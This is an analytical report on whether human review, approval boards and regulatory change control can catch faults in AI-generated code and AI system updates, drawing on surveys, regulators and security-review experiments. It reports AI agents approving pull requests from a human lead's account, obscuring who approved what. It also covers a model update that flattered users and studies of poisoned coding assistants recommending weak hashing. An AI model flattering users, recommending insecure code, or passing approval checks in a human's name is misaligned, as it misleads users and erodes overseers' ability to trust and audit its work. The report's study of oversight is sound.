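A person can read six or seven ordinary pull requests in a day, so that figure alone doesn't show either that the engineers were rubber-stamping or that they read everything. One engineer reported usually reading a good part of a change but not every line, and having agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and made the decision. Approving a change again after a routine update took almost no effort, but it counts the same as an approval after a careful first reading.

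Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after the rule came in (18 of 344), compared with 2.7% before it (12 of 442). The rule may have led to more objections, but the numbers are small, and Manji warns that they don't show how closely reviewers read the code. The median time from opening to merging also rose, from 1 hour to 21.7 hours, but the firm changed its testing and merging procedures and worked through a backlog in the same weeks, so the rule may not be the main cause.

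Many approvals didn't clearly come from a person. From 3 October, GitHub recorded a valid approval for each of the 263 changes that people and agents merged into the main version. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent submitted from the account of Manji, the technical lead. An auditor looking at GitHub would see these as Manji's approvals. Manji made some of the decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which.

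In the same case, good review also caught a problem that the automated checks had missed. One engineer ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, and the team fixed it before merging. The engineer approved two other changes on condition that somebody first corrected a figure. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so both were merged uncorrected, even though the reviewer had been competent enough to find the problem.

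<br>

### Why AI help hasn't removed the bottleneck

Most reviewers use AI too. Of the 2,590 people in Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% had used it for reviewing, most commonly to understand a pull request. Among those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster.

Yet Newman and colleagues found that people who had used AI for review or seen its comments did not report less difficulty with the volume of reviews, and neither did those who had done either more often. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, with a correlation of 0.16.

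The survey result probably doesn't mean that AI makes reviewing harder, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try AI. One interviewee built a review agent because reviewing could otherwise have filled an eight-hour day. Without AI, these people might be further behind. Still, the survey suggests that an organisation is unlikely to solve the problem by giving its reviewers an AI tool and changing nothing else.

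AI contributes much more to review at some firms than at others. In Chen and Stratton's sample, 80% of companies used some form of AI review by March 2026, but UA.News reports that AI agents wrote only 23.3% of review comments. At the company with the doubling target, bots wrote about half of all comments.

If the 35% rise in comments per pull request includes comments by AI, and AI wrote almost none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%. The near-doubling in change requests from human reviewers is therefore better evidence that people reviewed more closely or found more to object to.

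Reviewers across hundreds of companies seem to have objected more and taken longer, while at one company they examined a smaller share of the work. These findings are compatible because an average over many companies can rise even if some of them let more code through unread. At the single company, AI-labelled pull requests also drew more comments than others in the same month, even as the share with any human comment fell. Companies that require human approval will tend to see longer waits, while those that allow automatic approval can keep waits short but must then rely on what the automatic reviewer finds.

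### What a stable revert rate can show

At the company with the doubling target, *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests while human review was shrinking. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 at April 2026 levels of AI use, but the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. If thinner review had let much more broken code through, the share of reverts should have risen.

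The researchers also looked for less visible repairs, in the form of later bug fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so nearly all of the difference seems to be due to authors being busier at those times. The remaining gap was about half a point or less after both one week and two weeks, which is well within chance.

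This is good evidence that the quality of the company's code did not suddenly collapse when people stopped reading all of it. It also raises the possibility that much of the human review the company gave up had been preventing few of the faults that lead to reverts, which would weaken the case for approval rules.

Security flaws are different because code can contain one and still do everything its users want. Suppose a web page shows customers their invoices but never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it. The page works for honest customers, so nobody has a reason to revert the change. The flaw becomes apparent only when somebody tries another invoice number, perhaps a year later, and the developers may well fix it then with a new change instead of a revert. The researchers note that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

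The number of flaws can also grow while the revert rate stays stable. Suppose that 1% of pull requests contain a security flaw, that human reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in pull requests they comment on and none elsewhere, and that AI reviewers catch nothing. These assumptions are invented, and the last two are deliberately pessimistic. Of 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, 10 would be flawed and between 7 and 8 flaws would get through. By April 2026, 3,100 pull requests would contain 31 flaws, and 27 would get through. Flaws would enter the program three and a half times as fast, but the share of pull requests that introduced one would rise only from 0.77% to 0.87%. Even if developers eventually reverted every flawed change, the revert rate would barely move.

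Most of that increase would come from the higher volume of pull requests. If reviewers had kept commenting on 39% of them, 24 flaws would still have got through. To estimate how many flaws actually get through, the company would need security specialists to re-examine a random sample of merged pull requests, including those that no person reviewed, and count the flaws.

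## What happens when a committee must approve each change?

Changes wait longer, and there is little evidence that fewer of them fail. Most of what we know comes from ordinary software, because companies were sending software changes to committees long before they had AI systems. A colleague reviewing code can read the code itself, but committee members usually decide from a written description, often of a system that none of them works on.

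### From request to decision

A *change advisory board* (CAB) is a group that helps to assess, prioritise, authorise and schedule changes to an organisation's IT systems. This definition comes from *Implementing Technology Change*, in which the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined more than a million changes that firms made in 2019.

The person who wants a change submits a form to the board explaining what the change is, why the organisation needs it and what could go wrong. Under *Change management*, the procedure of the open-source payments project Mojaloop, this person also attends board meetings to give further information. One person then makes the change and another validates it.

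Firms use different approval processes for different kinds of change. The FCA calls a change *major* if the firm considers it high-risk or high-impact, and such a change usually needs approval from management and the board. An *emergency* change, such as a repair during an outage, goes through a faster process because waiting for the next meeting would do more harm.

Boards also exist because of *segregation of duties*, the principle that somebody other than the author must approve a change. Frameworks that require it include payment-card standards and US government security rules, according to DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a report from a research programme on how organisations deliver software. Approval by a single colleague, rather than a board, also satisfies the principle.

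AI governance committees still use forms and meetings, but they usually review a planned use of AI rather than every later edit. Microsoft has its teams refer a system for extra review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure someone physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. This limits the number of cases. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, requires a clinical prediction model to pass a review before it moves from one stage of its life to the next. In one stage, the model makes predictions from real patients' data, but clinicians don't see the predictions. The committee can then judge results as well as a proposal.

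Approving a use leaves open who approves later changes to it. If a hospital committee approves a tool for summarising patient notes in March and the supplier replaces the underlying model in June, the committee has not reviewed the system now in use. If the hospital sends every such update back to the committee, it returns to per-change approval and its delays.

### How much a committee can get through

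The firms in the FCA's sample made nearly 68,000 major changes in 2019, or around 50 a week for the average firm. A single board spending ten minutes on each of those 50 would have to meet for more than eight hours a week. Large firms may have had several boards, and some major changes may never have reached one. But members with a caseload close to that size can't examine each change closely.

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies the security of cloud services for federal agencies, has published clearer numbers, though they cover approvals of whole services rather than individual changes. FedRAMP (2025) reports that it began the 2025 financial year with nearly 90 services waiting and a plan to complete 50. At that rate, the backlog alone would have taken about 22 months to clear, and final authorisation was already taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. FedRAMP completed 131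 authorisations that year through its established process. In a July progress report, FedRAMP (2025) said that the queue averaged under 15 services and a typical review took under five weeks.

FedRAMP achieved this partly by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its board also narrowed the final review. Reviewers had been trying to eliminate all risk, but now they had to make sure that agencies had the information to decide for themselves. That change may have been sensible, but the faster times don't show whether reviewers missed more problems. FedRAMP could not easily have hired more reviewers instead, since it names hiring and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk.

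### Whether boards prevent failures

The FCA found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that boards in some firms rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA thought this raised questions about boards as a safeguard, and suggested that many of them may coordinate changes more than they inspect them.

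A high approval rate is weaker evidence against a board than it sounds. If 5% of proposed changes were flawed, a board that caught every one and raised no false alarms would approve 95%. People may also prepare changes more carefully when they expect questions, so a board could improve changes without rejecting any. Major changes would probably fail more often than others with or without a board, because they are complex and hard to split up. A board that rejects nothing for a year is harder to defend, unless hardly any of its firm's changes failed.

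Firms speed up some of the checks on emergency changes. On average, 1.5% of these changes caused a new incident, slightly less than for other kinds of change. This suggests that the full process doesn't prevent many failures, but the comparison is imperfect. When a repair goes wrong during an outage, staff may record the problem under the incident they already have open, and people may be more careful in an emergency.

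Some of the FCA's findings support formal governance. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had a smaller share of changes that led to incidents than firms with newer arrangements. Firms that made more use of DevOps, in which the people who build software work closely with those who run it, had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA considered the sample too small for a definite conclusion. However, firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, and releasing often is hard if every change has to wait for a meeting.

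DORA tested the effect of boards more directly in a 2019 survey of almost 1,000 people who work in technology. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an external body, such as a CAB, or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data supported the idea that extra approvals slow delivery and lead teams to release larger batches less often, which tends to make each release riskier.

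DORA sorted teams into four groups by how often they release, how long finished code takes to reach users, how fast they recover from failures and how many of their changes fail:

| | Low performers | Elite performers |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Between monthly and every six months | On demand, several times a day |
| Time from committed code to running code | One to six months | Less than a day |
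| Time to restore service | One week to one month | Less than an hour |
| Changes that fail | 46–60% | 0–15% |

Low performers made up only 12% of the sample. Even if external approval makes low performance 2.6 times as likely, fewer than a third of the respondents who had external approval can have been low performers. The link is also partly built into the measure, because the time code takes to reach users includes the time it spends waiting for approval. A two-week wait for a board adds two weeks to that time and so counts as worse performance, whatever the board achieves.

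The finding about failures matters more, but the survey measured failure rates too coarsely to support it well. DORA sorted the rates into six bands, the best of which runs from 0% to 15%, so an approval board that cut failures from 8% to 4% would leave its organisation in the same band. The FCA's figures would put the average UK financial firm in that band too, so DORA could hardly have detected the improvement that a bank's approval board might make.

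The survey also cannot show whether approval boards cause poor delivery performance. DORA collected all the answers at about the same time and analysed them with a model based on correlations. An organisation may set up a board because its changes keep failing, and DORA observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. Old, tightly connected systems could lead to both more failures and more caution. DORA also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, then asked them to pass the survey on. The sample therefore leans towards people who know DevOps, many of whom may have already disliked boards. The link between change approvals and delivery performance met only the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, while most links in DORA's main model met a much stricter one.

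The 2018 book *Accelerate*, an earlier work by some of the same researchers, reported similar results. As quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, it linked external approval to slower delivery and slower recovery but found no correlation with failure rates. This evidence also comes from surveys, so it adds less than an independent study of change records would.

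There is therefore good evidence that approval boards delay changes. It remains unclear whether they prevent a modest number of failures. If they do, a bank might reasonably accept some delay.

DORA recommends that another member of the team approve every change, supported by automated tests and monitoring. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications, and that treating all changes equally leaves no time for the ones that need concentration. However, DORA was recommending peer review in 2019, before coding agents gave colleagues so much more to read. An organisation that abolishes its board today gives the work to reviewers who are already short of time.

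An organisation that has to keep its approval board can at least explain how the board works. In the 2019 survey, respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, although this may only be because good organisations explain their processes better.

### Approving kinds of change in advance

Regulators face the same problem when they supervise companies that constantly update their products. One answer is the *pre-authorised change*, in which a regulator or committee approves a kind of change in advance, within stated limits, so that nobody has to approve each instance.

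Under FedRAMP's older process, federal officials had to approve most of the significant changes to a cloud service, meaning those likely to have a real effect on its security or privacy. Routine recurring changes were exempt, according to FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*. FedRAMP says a few overburdened agency security teams delayed new features for the whole government. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group with an interest in lighter rules, put the delay in 2023 at 4 to 12 months per request.

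The White House budget office then told FedRAMP to let providers deploy changes without advance approval for each one. In its April 2025 draft of the new rules, FedRAMP called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that also made services less secure by obstructing improvements. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) opened the new procedure to providers generally in February 2026, as an option. The version in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), launched that June, becomes compulsory for existing certifications from January 2027, with a grace period. It sorts changes like this:

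| Kind of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and code fixes | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that involves training on federal customer data | Give notice at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before, then within 5 of finishing and within 5 of completing the checks |
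| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different class | Go through a new assessment |

A federal agency gets six weeks' notice of a transformative change and can raise concerns in that time, but the provider doesn't need the agency's consent. FedRAMP can still require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance. In an emergency, providers may make even transformative changes first and send the paperwork later.

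The provider now makes the important decision, which is how to classify a change, and must keep records of it for FedRAMP to inspect. FedRAMP's examples don't mention edits to a system prompt, so a provider could probably classify many such edits as routine, and its customers would then receive no notice. The draft rules required an independent assessor's agreement before a provider could make a transformative change. The 2026 rules only recommend an assessor's review, and only where the decision needs human judgement.

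FedRAMP argues for the new procedure on the grounds that the old one caused delays. Its 2025 account does not include the number of dangerous changes that agencies stopped under the old procedure, so it is impossible to tell how much protection federal agencies are giving up. It could be very little, if the overburdened teams were approving most of the changes they received.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for much more detail before it allows changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. For AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

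Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and expects to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. In its plan, the company would specify which test images it will use, how many strokes the retrained software must find and what happens if it finds fewer. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can retrain the software, run the tests and release the new version without another submission. If it wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to make a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

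The FDA approves a test and a pass mark, and the manufacturer applies them. This saves the manufacturer the time that a new review would take, but only for updates that it foresaw well enough to describe. Safety depends on how well the test measures what matters to patients. Retrained software could keep its average accuracy while getting worse on scans from one hospital, and it would still pass if the plan only set a pass mark for the average.

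Article 43 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. If a system keeps learning after it goes on the market, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had determined it by the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. An unforeseen change still requires a new assessment if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

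This resembles the FDA's arrangement, except that often no outside regulator is involved. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and so approves its own list of future changes. Because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet, the rule has no track record on speed or safety.

### A fault that the measurements missed

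The best argument for keeping human judgement in release decisions comes from OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published an account of its decision to release the update that May.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used for release decisions measured flattery. The people in charge weighed the testers' vague objection against the good results and approved the release. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

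The testers had sensed a real fault but had no power to stop the release. OpenAI later promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good. A change control plan like the FDA's might not have helped, because the update did well on the tests OpenAI had chosen. Releasing it automatically once it passed would have had the same result.

This is one case, and OpenAI wrote about it knowing how it ended. Testers may have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. OpenAI's account doesn't include their false-alarm rate, which determines how much good work a veto would delay. The delay would be large if they object to every second release, but if they rarely object, it would be minimal and the company should probably listen. The number of updates also matters, because a company can spend several days on expert testing for a major new version of a model, but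 not for every small edit to a prompt.

### What a committee can judge from a form

Unlike OpenAI's testers, who had talked to the model, a committee often has only a form to go on. FedRAMP, for example, requires a notice in which the organisation making the change provides a short description of it, the reason for it, its effect on customers, a plan and timeline, an analysis of its business or security impact, and the name of the person who approved it.

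A committee can use such a form to judge whether the purpose is acceptable, for example whether a hospital should let a model decide which patients get a follow-up call. It can notice which patients the testing left out, such as those who don't speak the language used in the tests. It can also decide how many missed cases the hospital will tolerate in return for shorter waits. Programmers have no special authority on these questions, and a nurse or a lawyer may see things that they don't. DORA also recommends that boards keep weighing in on decisions in which an organisation trades speed against risk.

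But committee members can't tell from the form whether the description is accurate or complete. For the web page that shows customers their invoices without checking whose invoice it is, the author would correctly write that customers can now view their invoices online. The author wouldn't mention the missing check because they didn't know about it, and the committee wouldn't find it by discussing the form. Participants in the FCA's workshops wanted boards to include carefully chosen members and technical experts. That helps if the experts look at the change itself, but an expert who reads only the form can do little more than ask better questions.

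The form therefore limits the share of flawed changes the committee can catch. Suppose three in ten security flaws leave some trace on the form. A committee that spots every trace will stop 30% of the flawed changes, and longer meetings or more members won't raise that figure. The committee could catch more if it asked for test results, or if one member spent half an hour before the meeting trying to make the system misbehave.

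## How well do reviewers find security flaws in code?

Reviewers often miss security flaws that are plainly visible in the code. Their success depends heavily on the kind of flaw and on whether they were asked to look for security problems. In two experiments with about 150 people each, the hit rate for a given flaw, meaning the share of reviewers who found it, ranged from 3% to 65% when nobody had mentioned security.

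In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues ran a controlled study in which they asked developers to find vulnerable code planted in the web application Anchor CMS, according to a paper reposted by HackerNoon. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes the developers' effectiveness as relatively low. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that Edmundson and colleagues thought manual review could be impractical because it takes several people to find a vulnerability. The two papers by Braz and colleagues also describe newer experiments that help explain why one reviewer is often not enough.

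### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

In the 2021 experiment, 146 people reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Most were working developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. They didn't know the study was about security. Braz and colleagues planted one of two flaws, chosen at random, in the code each person reviewed. Both flaws came from failing to check what a user enters.

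Eighty participants reviewed code that inserted an employee ID directly into a database query. This allows *SQL injection*, a textbook flaw in which an attacker enters query language instead of an ID to change what the query does. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted any whole number as a quantity, even a negative one. If a program like this deducts holiday from an allowance, a request for minus five days adds five days to it.

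After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Found in first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

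Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection as the quantity flaw (65% against 21%). The paper says they were seven times more likely, but this is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't. The odds were 52 to 28 for the injection and 14 to 52 for the quantity flaw.

Many reviewers who found the injection said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who found the unchecked quantity were more likely to mention a habit, such as always checking what users can enter. Reviewers apparently recognise known attacks much more easily than they work out new ones, even when the underlying mistake is the same.

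The warning helped 46% of those who had missed the injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked quantity. Some said they had been looking at code quality the first time, so they had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. Three people had noticed the injection at once but weren't confident enough to report it. In the code with the unchecked quantity, eight people mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

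It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the warning, because no comparison group looked again without one. A second look alone might have been enough for some reviewers. An organisation couldn't give this warning in ordinary work, since it doesn't know which changes are flawed. It can only ask reviewers to look for security problems in general, which the researchers tested next.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

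For the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues recruited 150 participants to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a website. Everyone's code had the same two flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. The program also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated *hash function*. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters that should be hard to turn back into the password, but MD5 is so fast that attackers can try enormous numbers of guesses.

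The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no instructions about security. The other three were asked to look for security issues, and two of these also received a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
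| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Asking reviewers to focus on security about tripled the share who found at least one vulnerability, from 24% (8 of 33) to 72% (84 of 117). The abstract's figure, that it made them eight times as likely to detect one, is also a ratio of odds, which rose from 0.32 to 2.5.

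Tripling the probability is still a very large gain for a sentence or two of instructions, but it doesn't make an individual reviewer reliable. Of the 117 people who knew to look for security issues, 33 found neither flaw and only 43 found both.

The gain also suggests that reviewers don't normally think about security much, even if they believe they do. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners and first asked what kinds of problem they look for in reviews. Only 9 mentioned security, but once the survey brought it up, 111 said that they always consider it. Some may have thought it too obvious to mention, but the experiment makes this less convincing. Of the 182, 126 worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security, but two-thirds said that companies provided no security training.

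Neither checklist made a significant further difference, although both had items that pointed to the planted flaws. A checklist can remind reviewers to consider whether an algorithm is strong, but they still need the knowledge to judge it. One participant thought about MD5 during the review and wrongly decided it was a good choice. Others ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. Some benefited, including one who returned to the logging code because of a checklist item and found the password there. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points, so checklists may help a little.

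In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the logged password, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. The researchers didn't assign review times at random, so more careful people may have taken longer. But if time itself helps, a reviewer who skims to shorten a queue will lose some of the benefit of the instructions.

The experiment also does not show whether looking for security problems makes people overlook other faults, because the researchers had tried to remove every other fault from the code.

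### Accepting code from an AI assistant

A developer who uses an AI assistant must decide whether to accept its code, usually before any colleague sees it. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested how people make this decision when the assistant gives bad advice. They asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, participants had an assistant resembling ChatGPT, manipulated to recommend MD5.

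The researchers tried security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and published guidelines on password storage. These measures improved security awareness, but 32% of those warned about insecure suggestions still accepted a weak one, mistakenly thinking it was secure, and many of them were confident in their choice. As with the checklists, the help could direct people's attention to the right place, but some still misjudged what they found there.

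Assistants that nobody has tampered with may be less harmful. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, gave a similar password task to 80 freelancers, who could choose their own AI tools. Telling participants to store passwords securely significantly improved the results, and also telling them to use AI didn't weaken this effect. Participants encouraged both to use AI and to focus on security scored higher than participants who didn't use AI. Many participants doubted the assistants' security advice but still copied the assistants' code.

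Yardim and colleagues also summarise *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh and colleagues, 2023), which tested assistants that attackers had corrupted. Developers using tools that generate whole blocks of code were more likely to include insecure code than those using code-completion tools or no tool, possibly because people check a finished block less closely than a line they are still writing.

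These experiments measured the security of code that people wrote, so they don't show how often reviewers catch flaws in a colleague's AI-generated pull request. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) comes closer. It describes 14 coding sessions in which developers worked with AI-generated code. Only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the code took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the logged-in session, which let anyone edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI about other security concerns, and it brought up attacks that overload a server. The remaining 12 didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

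A sample of 14 is too small to give a reliable rate, but two out of 14 is consistent with the 2022 experiment, in which few people found either flaw without being asked to look for security problems. The participant who questioned the AI succeeded despite not spotting the problem alone, so asking an assistant for criticism can be useful even when its first answer is flawed.

### Whether specialists do better

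Security specialists probably find more flaws, but there is little direct evidence. Before the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues had two security engineers, with five and two years of security experience, review the code. Both engineers found both flaws, as did 37% of the main participants who knew to look for security issues. Two reviewers no better than those participants would both succeed about 14% of the time, so a sample of two engineers is too small to show that specialists do better.

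Years of professional development experience did not significantly predict who found the flaws in either experiment, after the researchers accounted for other factors. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code often did better, as did people who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while writing code. In the 2022 experiment, people who said they considered vulnerabilities were also better at finding the logged password, but not at finding the use of MD5. An organisation may therefore gain little by picking security reviewers by seniority. It would do better to test candidates on code with known flaws.

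A specialist who finds a flaw must also decide how serious it is, and specialists often disagree. They commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which a rater answers eight questions about a flaw and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high severity and anything above that as critical. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users, who had used the system for six and a half years on average, to score descriptions of common flaws.

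One question in CVSS is whether a flaw in one component can affect resources beyond that component's security boundary. One rater said that asking ten people would get you "10 coin tosses". For each of five flaws, about 60% of the raters said no and 40% said yes.

Raters didn't always agree with their own earlier scores either. When 59 of them rescored two of the same flaws nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity category. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed category. A company that blocks every release with a high-severity flaw could therefore block one release and allow another with the same flaw, because the flaw was rated differently each time.

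Wunder and colleagues found no link between years of using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of security flaws, and correct answers. Raters who consulted the official CVSS documentation while scoring did better, but 30% of raters had never read it. The researchers mainly blame unclear definitions, so better guidance might improve consistency more than hiring raters with more experience. The raters knew what each flaw was before they started, so these results don't show how well specialists find flaws.

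An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, compared how accurately security experts, information security students and computer science students scored flaws. The computer science students were less accurate than the other two groups, which suggests that training in security helps. Scores still varied widely among the experts and the information security students.

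### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each find 40% of flaws, and one finding a flaw makes the other neither more nor less likely to find it. Each misses 60% of flaws, so 36% (60% of 60%) are missed by both, and together they find 64%.

That calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of the flaws are familiar and each reviewer finds 70% of them, while the other half are unfamiliar and each reviewer finds only 10%. Each still finds 40% overall. Together, they find 91% of the familiar flaws and 19% of the unfamiliar ones, which averages out at 55%. In general, if *p* is the chance that one reviewer finds a particular flaw, then

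share found by two = 1 − (1 − average *p*)² − variance of *p*.

The variance measures how much *p* differs between flaws. Here it is 0.09, which accounts for the drop from 64% to 55%. The second reviewer mostly finds flaws that the first has already found, because both tend to miss the same flaws.

Each additional reviewer helps less than the one before. Five reviewers would find 92% of flaws if all were equally easy to find, but only 70% in the example with two kinds of flaw. The first-review rates in the 2021 experiment suggest that three independent reviewers would have at least a 90% chance of catching the SQL injection, but that it would take ten to have the same chance of catching the unchecked quantity.

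Asking reviewers to look for security problems takes much less effort than adding more reviewers. Four reviewers without that instruction would together have about a 61% chance of noticing the use of MD5, roughly the same as one reviewer who had been asked to look for security problems.

A second reviewer is more useful if they know different things from the first. The only uninstructed participant who found the logged password in the 2022 study worked at a bank that warned staff about sensitive information in logs. That person could have complemented a reviewer who knew cryptography well. A second reviewer with the same background as the first would have been less useful, and even less so if either one relaxed because the other was also checking.

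A second reading also takes time from other work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes are flawed and two reviewers can each read 500. If they divide the changes between them and each finds 40% of the flaws, they catch four. If both read the same 500 and together find 64% of the flaws there, they catch only 3.2 on average, because nobody reads the other 500. Double review catches more flaws only if the changes they both read contain more than 62.5% of the flaws, so the organisation has to be fairly good at identifying risky changes in advance.

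A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each independently object to 10% of sound changes, and one objection is enough to stop a change, together they will stop 19% of sound changes.

### How far the experiments apply to ordinary work

Every participant in the two review experiments received flawed code, so the results can't show how often reviewers object to sound code, or whether asking them to look for security problems makes them do so more often. If the instructions tripled false alarms along with correct detections, a team whose changes are nearly all sound would face many more needless delays.

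The participants also reviewed only one change each, so they may have done better than someone reading the tenth pull request of the day. They were volunteers, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment didn't finish it. People interested in code review were probably more likely to persist. On the other hand, nobody would suffer if they missed something, and according to the 2021 paper, people pay more attention when the stakes are higher.

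Unfamiliar code could have made the task harder. A colleague who knows the holiday system might immediately see why a negative number matters. But familiarity can also lead people to assume that another part of the program handles security, and Braz and Bacchelli found that such assumptions can make reviewers disregard security. Even in the 2022 experiment, where the code was unfamiliar, one participant accepted MD5 because they expected the algorithm could be configured elsewhere.

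Participants could read the code but couldn't run it. Someone testing the holiday program could have entered a negative number and watched what happened, which takes much less insight than predicting the result from the code. In the survey, some practitioners said certain vulnerabilities appear only when the code runs.

Four planted flaws are also too few to represent the range of possible security flaws. The gap between the results for the SQL injection and the unchecked quantity shows how much a result can depend on which flaw the researchers choose. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) criticises existing studies of code review for concentrating on known vulnerabilities and neglecting the coding weaknesses that can lead to them.

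Studies of real projects are more realistic, but their results are mixed. Thompson and Wagner, cited by Braz and colleagues, studied more than 3,000 open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Other studies also found benefits from more reviews and reviewers, but a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, contradicted them. Another study found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws. It is impossible to tell whether that is too few without knowing how many flaws the code contained.

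The experiments were easier than real reviews in one respect, because participants could see everything they needed to find the flaws. Practitioners in Braz and Bacchelli's survey said it was hard to spot security problems that arise from interactions between parts of the code. A change that is safe on its own can be dangerous because of a function in a file the reviewer never opens. A second reviewer who reads only the same change would probably miss the problem too.

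## Do people notice faults in AI work that looks finished?

People often miss faults in AI work that looks finished, even when they check it and feel sure of it. In one experiment, people overseeing a coding agent fixed 39% of the defects that had passed the automated checks. In another, most physicians failed to correct the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The reviewers in the security experiments had no record of whether the code they read worked, but AI work often comes with passing tests, a tidy summary or a list of completed steps, which can make reviewers less likely to suspect a fault.

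### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, such as adding up members' charges. A coding agent wrote a solution to each task. Each person received two correct solutions, two with a visible failure and two with a *silent defect*. A visible failure made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. A silent defect broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functionality.

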